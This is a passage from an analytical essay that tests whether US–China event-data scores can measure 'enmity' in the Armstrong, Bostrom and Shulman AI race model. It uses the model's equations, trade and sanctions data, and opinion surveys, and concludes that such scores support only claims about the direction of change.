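AI-specific acts can be compared directly with the whole relationship only in 2024. Under Schrodt's weights, the four AI-specific acts that year average −2.4 and the seven acts in Fan and colleagues' list average −2.8. These samples are too small to show that AI was the friendlier part of the relationship, but they are some evidence that the two governments did not treat each other much worse over AI than over everything else that year.

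For 2022 and 2023 the only published baseline is the smoothed alignment score, which had returned to roughly its 1960s level of −0.4. Acts would have to average about −4.0 a year to keep it there. The AI mean is below that mark in 2022 and above it in 2023, though in the wider series it is below in both years. The baseline stops after 2024. The general record since then is mixed. Trade tensions eased at the end of 2025, and the presidents visited each other's capitals in 2026. But tensions over Taiwan rose in December 2025, when Washington announced an arms package of about $11 billion for the island, Beijing sanctioned American defence firms in response, and China held large live-fire exercises around Taiwan. Testing whether relations over AI changed before the wider relationship did would require a monthly series, which nobody has yet published for this period.

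A mean of +1.3 is still low by international standards. In Fan's data, the average act in the 2020s between pairs that include a major nation scored +3.7. The comparison is rough because his model adjusts its scores and covers all subjects, but it suggests that in 2026 the two governments were behaving less cooperatively over AI than most pairs of countries do in general.

The ten material acts in the main table average −6.5, while the 14 verbal acts average +1.4. Only one material act, the H200 rule, is friendly, so most of the recent improvement consists of promises and meetings. There are only two material acts in 2026, one easing a restriction and one adding a new one. Most of the earlier restrictions remained in force throughout, but the yearly mean counts each only in the year it began.

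## Can the score stand for enmity over AI?

To use an event score in a model of an AI race, an analyst has to convert an average of past acts into a value for enmity, which is how much one competitor would mind the other's success.

### Enmity in the race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

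| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| Its own AI succeeds safely | 1 |
| A rival's AI succeeds safely | 1 − e |
| Any team's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, and they assume that all teams have the same enmity toward each other.

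Under these payoffs, letting a rival succeed safely is worth 1 − e to a government. Gambling on its own project, which succeeds with probability p and otherwise causes a disaster, is worth p. The government therefore prefers to gamble whenever the risk of disaster, 1 − p, is below e. This makes enmity the highest risk of disaster that a government would accept to succeed in its rival's place. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In this model, a government with an e of 0.1 would tolerate a risk of up to 10%.

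Armstrong and colleagues first work out the risk when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams those cases have a probability of 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

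s = μ ÷ (e × n)

The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With two teams and μ = 0.5, increasing e from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 50 to 75 percent. Neither team cuts corners if e is below 0.25.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). More enmity means more risk in all three versions.

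### Two rules for filling in the number

Let S be the annual event score, from −1 to +1, and e the level of enmity. One simple rule is e = (1 − S)/2, which gives 0 for a fully cooperative year, 0.5 for a neutral one and 1 for a fully hostile one. Another is e = max(0, −S), which gives 0 unless the score is negative.

For 2024, S is −0.243 with the published list of acts and −0.022 with the most generous coding of the two missing meetings. The table shows the risk of disaster for two teams with μ = 0.5, under both rules and for both scores.

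| Rule | Coding of 2024 | e | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − S)/2 | Published list | 0.62 | 60% | 79% | 73% |
| (1 − S)/2 | Generous | 0.51 | 51% | 78% | 67% |
| max(0, −S) | Published list | 0.24 | 0% | 73% | 41% |
| max(0, −S) | Generous | 0.02 | 0% | 67% | 4% |

The calculated risk for the same year ranges from zero to 79 percent. With public information, adding two meetings and coding them generously lowers the risk by six points under one rule and by 37 under the other, though the actual relationship hasn't changed. The risks in the private-information column barely change, because the teams finish so close together that even slight enmity makes a small cut in safety worthwhile. The event data also contain no estimate of μ, and with μ = 1 the 60 percent in the first row would fall to 20.

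The rules differ mainly in what a neutral relationship means, and both give some implausible results. Under the first, two countries with a neutral score would each accept a 50 percent risk of disaster to succeed instead of the other. Even an average pair of major economies, with an alignment score of 0.32 in 2010–2024, would accept a risk of one in three. The second rule sets enmity too low. It gives zero for the US and the Soviet Union in 1972, when their average score was +6.9 but each had nuclear missiles aimed at the other. It is hard to believe that the US would not have minded the Soviet Union getting a decisive new technology first.

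Many other curves would fit equally well. To choose between them, an analyst would need some pairs of governments whose enmity is already known, and there are none. The ends of the two scales also don't correspond, since the bottom of the Goldstein scale is a military attack and e = 1 refers to an AI disaster. Better event data would not solve either problem. Fan's audit doesn't help with converting hostility into e, because it tested only whether people and a model agree on how hostile an act is.

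A survey could show how the event scores relate to the risk people would accept. Researchers could offer officials or specialists the gamble described above for several countries, such as Britain, India, China and Russia, and plot the answers against the scores. The first rule would be closer to the truth if the accepted risk fell steadily as relations improved, and the second if respondents accepted almost no risk to beat any friendly country. People's answers to questions about hypothetical catastrophes are not very reliable, but the survey would at least measure the right quantity.

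The model's teams are developers, and American laboratories race each other as well as Chinese ones. A US–China score doesn't measure how much two American companies would mind each other's success. This could matter a lot, because at e = 0.24 the no-information risk is 59 percent with five teams, compared with zero with two.

### Acts as evidence of what governments want

Even with a perfect conversion rule, the score would stand for enmity only if countries' acts reflected their own preferences. *A Network Approach to Geopolitics* (Liu, Redding and colleagues, 2026) argues that what a country does depends on both its own interests and its partners' influence. Its example is India's abstention from the March 2022 UN vote condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The reason may have been India's own interests, its long ties to Russia or both, and the vote alone doesn't show which. Chip controls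 raise the same problem, because American restrictions on chipmaking equipment depend on matching Dutch and Japanese ones. A Dutch export restriction is a hostile act toward China, but it may reflect American preferences more than Dutch ones.

The objection is weaker for the United States. Liu and colleagues separate the two forces by using 37 variables on domestic politics and institutions to measure what countries want, and UN votes to measure what they do. They find that American actions reflect changes in the country's own interests most fully, while China's partners do more to keep its actions from changing. If this also applies to technology, American actions are a better guide to preferences than Chinese ones. But domestic institutions are a very indirect measure of what a government wants from AI.

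Fear is a harder problem, because a government may restrict chips without any enmity in the model's sense. Before anyone knows whether a rival's AI will be safe, a rival's victory is worth s × (1 − e), where s is the rival's level of safety. If Washington thought a Chinese project had a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster, it would value a Chinese victory at 0.5 even with e = 0, the same as for a perfectly safe project with e = 0.5. It would have equal reason to block either one, and the chip rule would get −8.0 in both cases. But evidence of good Chinese safety practices would reassure a fearful government and make no difference to one that simply didn't want China to win.

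Falling behind in the race can also lead to risky behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which unsafe actions brought a higher immediate payoff and faster progress, but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Players who fell behind took more unsafe actions. An analyst who saw only the actions might conclude that those players disliked their opponents more, when they were just losing. However, the setback affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment does not show what people would do if their unsafe choices also endangered the other side.

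Governments also impose restrictions so that they can trade them away later. Lin and colleagues asked 79 American specialists about China's conduct in the 2025 trade war. About 65 percent considered its strategy a mix of offence and defence, 27 percent mainly offensive, and fewer than 10 percent mainly defensive. Over two thirds thought China had used rare-earth restrictions well as a bargaining tool. Beijing suspended the most severe of those restrictions soon after imposing them, as part of the deal the two presidents reached in Busan, South Korea.

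The scores partly correct for this, because a restriction at −8.0 followed by its suspension at +7.0 sums to only −1.0, while a restriction that outlasts several deals is never offset. Restrictions that a government refuses to bargain away are therefore better evidence of enmity than restrictions in general. By this standard the American record is mixed, because Washington has relaxed its rules on some of Nvidia's chips but kept the controls on better ones.

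Friendly acts can also be part of a bargain. The trade consultations that included the AI talks of September 2026 also covered tariff reductions and new councils for trade and investment, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing may have wanted the AI talks for their own sake, or included them to make agreement on the other items more likely.

### Cooperation between hostile governments

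Governments can hold talks without committing to do anything. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), for example, describes the purpose of the AI dialogue as exchanging views on risks and benefits. One response is to drop verbal acts and use only material ones, but e depends heavily on which kind is counted. Material acts about AI since 2022 average −6.5, which gives an e of 0.83 under the first rule and 0.65 under the second. Verbal acts average +1.4, which gives 0.43 and zero.

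Cooperative acts are not generally empty, however. Fan and colleagues compared how trade among 32 major economies responds to the cooperative and hostile parts of the record. A one-point improvement in the cooperative part is followed by a rise in trade that peaks at about 26 percent, while an equal reduction in the hostile part is followed by a rise of about 15 percent. The cooperative part includes treaties and aid as well as meetings, so the result does not show that talks alone accomplish anything, but it is a reason not to drop cooperative acts from the score entirely.

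Even sincere cooperation is poor evidence of low enmity, because enemies have good reasons to cooperate against a shared danger. The race model implies this. When two teams race with no information, μ = 0.5 and enmity e = 0.9 (the maximum is 1), each chooses a safety level of 0.28 and has an expected payoff of 0.15. If both agree to be completely safe, each still wins half the time, and the expected payoff rises to 0.55. In this version of the model, two evenly matched teams prefer mutual safety to an unsafe race at every level of enmity from 0 to 1.

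Enmity affects whether such an agreement lasts, since a team that hates losing has more reason to cheat, but so does secrecy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rival firms that could agree to slow down research posing a shared risk of disaster. The longer a firm's progress stays hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more attractive cheating becomes. Two governments could therefore fail to keep an agreement because they cannot see into each other's laboratories, and a coder would record the failure as hostility. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Such an agreement would produce some of the friendliest scores in the series, even if each government minded the other's success as much as before.

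The secret acts that event data miss could distort the score in either direction, since they include private reassurance as well as theft. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their record misses covert commercial arrangements and that broad coverage only reduces the problem. For AI, the distortion may be systematic. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions proposals to sustain US–China cooperation by threatening to sabotage a rival. Under such an arrangement, the friendly acts would be public but most of the preparations for hostile ones would be secret, so the score would show the most cooperation when the threat was working.

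### Whether general hostility reaches AI

Two governments can be hostile in general but not over AI. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Geopolitical Alignments* (2026) distinguishes measures of agreement, such as similar UN votes, from measures of a relationship, such as alliances and arms sales. It also separates disputes over the world order from disputes over particular issues. A country's alignment can depend on the measure used. Saudi Arabia, for example, appears close to China on ideology but close to the United States on security ties. An event score measures a relationship. Enmity in the race model is narrower than either agreement or a relationship, because it concerns one possible outcome in one field.

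Survey evidence suggests that Chinese people can see the United States as a threat and still see common interests with it in technology. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Threat and Opportunity*, surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026. While 73 percent agreed that the United States threatened China's national security, 68 percent thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation, and 75 percent in economics and trade. Only 29 percent saw common interests in education, usually considered a safe subject for cooperation. But technological innovation is broader than AI, and someone can see a common interest in it and still dislike the idea of an American company building superintelligence first.

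Trade data suggest more spillover. Fan and colleagues find that deteriorating relations reduce trade most, and for longest, in a group of manufacturing industries that includes electronics and machinery. The effect is no stronger in industries the US government classifies as critical than in others. General hostility therefore does reach technology, but apparently as part of a broad decline in trade that does not target sensitive goods. The finding covers dozens of countries and several decades, so it may not hold for advanced chips, which Washington now singles out.

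### Tests against later acts

If the general score reflects something that matters for AI, it should predict later acts about AI. Nobody appears to have tested this, but Fan and colleagues have tested its link with sanctions and other trade restrictions. Among the 32 major economies, a fall in alignment of 0.26, about the size of the US–China drop around 2018, goes with a rise of 1.4 percentage points in the probability of trade sanctions. That is a substantial rise, since such sanctions are in place in only about 5 percent of cases. The same fall goes with about one more restrictive trade measure, compared with an average of 21. When they follow a fall over time, the probability of sanctions rises by 0.7 percentage points at first, and the effect persists for up to a decade.

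Tariffs show no such pattern. Fan and colleagues suggest that World Trade Organization rules kept countries from setting tariffs according to their quarrels. But American tariffs on China since 2018 clearly followed a quarrel, so this average may be a poor guide to US–China relations.

The sanctions result is partly circular, because sanctions are among the acts that make up the score. Fan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only non-economic acts and got similar results. Fan also rebuilt the score in the smaller database without the events directly tied to each outcome. Better relations were still associated with more trade and aid and fewer sanctions, though less strongly. Fan treats these links as evidence of what the score measures, not as proof of causation.

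This test is hard to apply to AI. Washington has some sanctions on Chinese firms in almost every year, so a yes-or-no measure would miss any tightening of them. The main AI series has only 24 acts over about 50 months, too few for a reliable monthly forecast. An analyst could add other pairs of countries with chip restrictions, such as Japan and China or the Netherlands and China, and remove all AI acts from the general score before using it as a predictor. A positive result would make the score useful for forecasting restrictions, but it would not show whether governments imposed them out of enmity, fear or a wish to bargain.

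If China answered each American chip rule with a restriction of its own, the series would be capturing a real exchange between governments, which would support its use as a measure of conflict. But a retaliatory act is weaker evidence of a fixed preference, because a government with very low enmity might retaliate every time to discourage further restrictions. The stronger the reciprocity, the less an analyst can infer about e from the number of hostile acts. A test of reciprocity would have to use the wider series, because the main one has so few Chinese acts.

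### Tests against opinion surveys

Surveys measure attitudes directly, so agreement with them would be better evidence. Fan and colleagues took views of other countries from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Among major economies, a one-point rise in alignment goes with a rise of 0.147 in favourable attitudes. The link is statistically clear but small. A fall of 0.26 in alignment would go with a drop of only about 0.04 in favourable attitudes.

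American opinion of China fell much further than that. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) reports that the favourable share dropped from 38 percent in 2018 to 26 percent in 2019. This share is not the same measure as Fan and colleagues' index, but it fell when the event score did. Comparisons with later years need more care, because Pew moved from telephone interviews to its own survey panel. In the spring of 2020, when Pew used both, 27 percent of phone respondents and 19 percent of panel respondents were favourable.

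The score and public opinion no longer match after 2024. The share of Americans who called China an enemy fell from 42 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in the spring of 2025 and 28 percent in January 2026, despite a year of trade war. The mean for acts about AI barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Party politics explains part of the difference, since the share of Democrats who called China an enemy fell from 22 to 14 percent between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, while the share of Republicans fell only from 45 to 44. Some Democrats may have come to see China less harshly because they disliked President Trump's policy toward it.

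The share of respondents who call China an enemy can also change for reasons that have little to do with China. It fell from 35 percent in January 2022 to 25 percent that spring, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, then rose to 38 percent a year later. Relations between Washington and Beijing did not improve and then worsen that quickly. People probably judged China less harshly for a while because Russia looked much worse.

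Chinese attitudes seem to have moved the other way in late 2025. Zeller and colleagues found that the share who saw the United States as a security threat rose from 61 percent in July and August to 73 percent in a later survey, even though the Busan deal came at the start of the later survey period. The first survey was a pilot with 1,428 people, so part of the increase may reflect differences between the samples. Zeller and colleagues also cite a 2025 Tsinghua University survey in which Chinese favourability toward the United States was at a recent high, though only 2.38 out of 5.

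If the rise is real, enmity was growing on one side and shrinking on the other. Neither Fan and colleagues' score nor the race model can show this, because each uses one number for both sides. The specialists whom Lin and colleagues surveyed disagreed even about China's side, with about half thinking Beijing saw the United States as a strategic competitor and almost as many thinking it saw an adversary.

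Public opinion is an imperfect check on the score because voters do not decide on export controls, and leaders may be much more or less hostile than the people they govern. Officials who work on AI would be the right group to survey, but they are few and unlikely to answer candidly.

### Uses that survive

An analyst should not put a value of e from event data into a race model and report the resulting risk. The score can still support a claim about the direction of change in enmity. The mean score for acts about AI rose from −6.0 in late 2022 to +1.3 in 2026. Under the first rule, e would fall from 0.80 to 0.43, and under the second from 0.60 to zero. The size of the fall depends on the rule, but e would fall under any rule in which enmity falls when the score rises.

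That agreement depends on the link between acts and enmity having stayed the same over those four years, which is doubtful. As AI systems became more powerful, both governments had more reason to talk about the danger even if they trusted each other no more than before. We can infer enmity from conduct most safely when verbal acts, material acts and opinion in both countries move together, and in 2026 they did not. Talks became friendlier and American opinion softened, but Washington eased one chip rule and added another, and the latest Chinese surveys gave conflicting results.

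The general score can also help forecast restrictions, since worse relations tend to precede sanctions. A sharp fall in the score would be a reason to expect new controls, including on technology, whatever their motive.

For the race model, it is better to try every value of e from 0 to 1 and see where the answer changes. With two teams, no information and μ = 0.5, corner-cutting begins at e = 0.25. The analyst can then ask specialists whether either government would accept a one-in-four risk of disaster to keep the other from succeeding first. They can debate this without a rule for converting the score to e.
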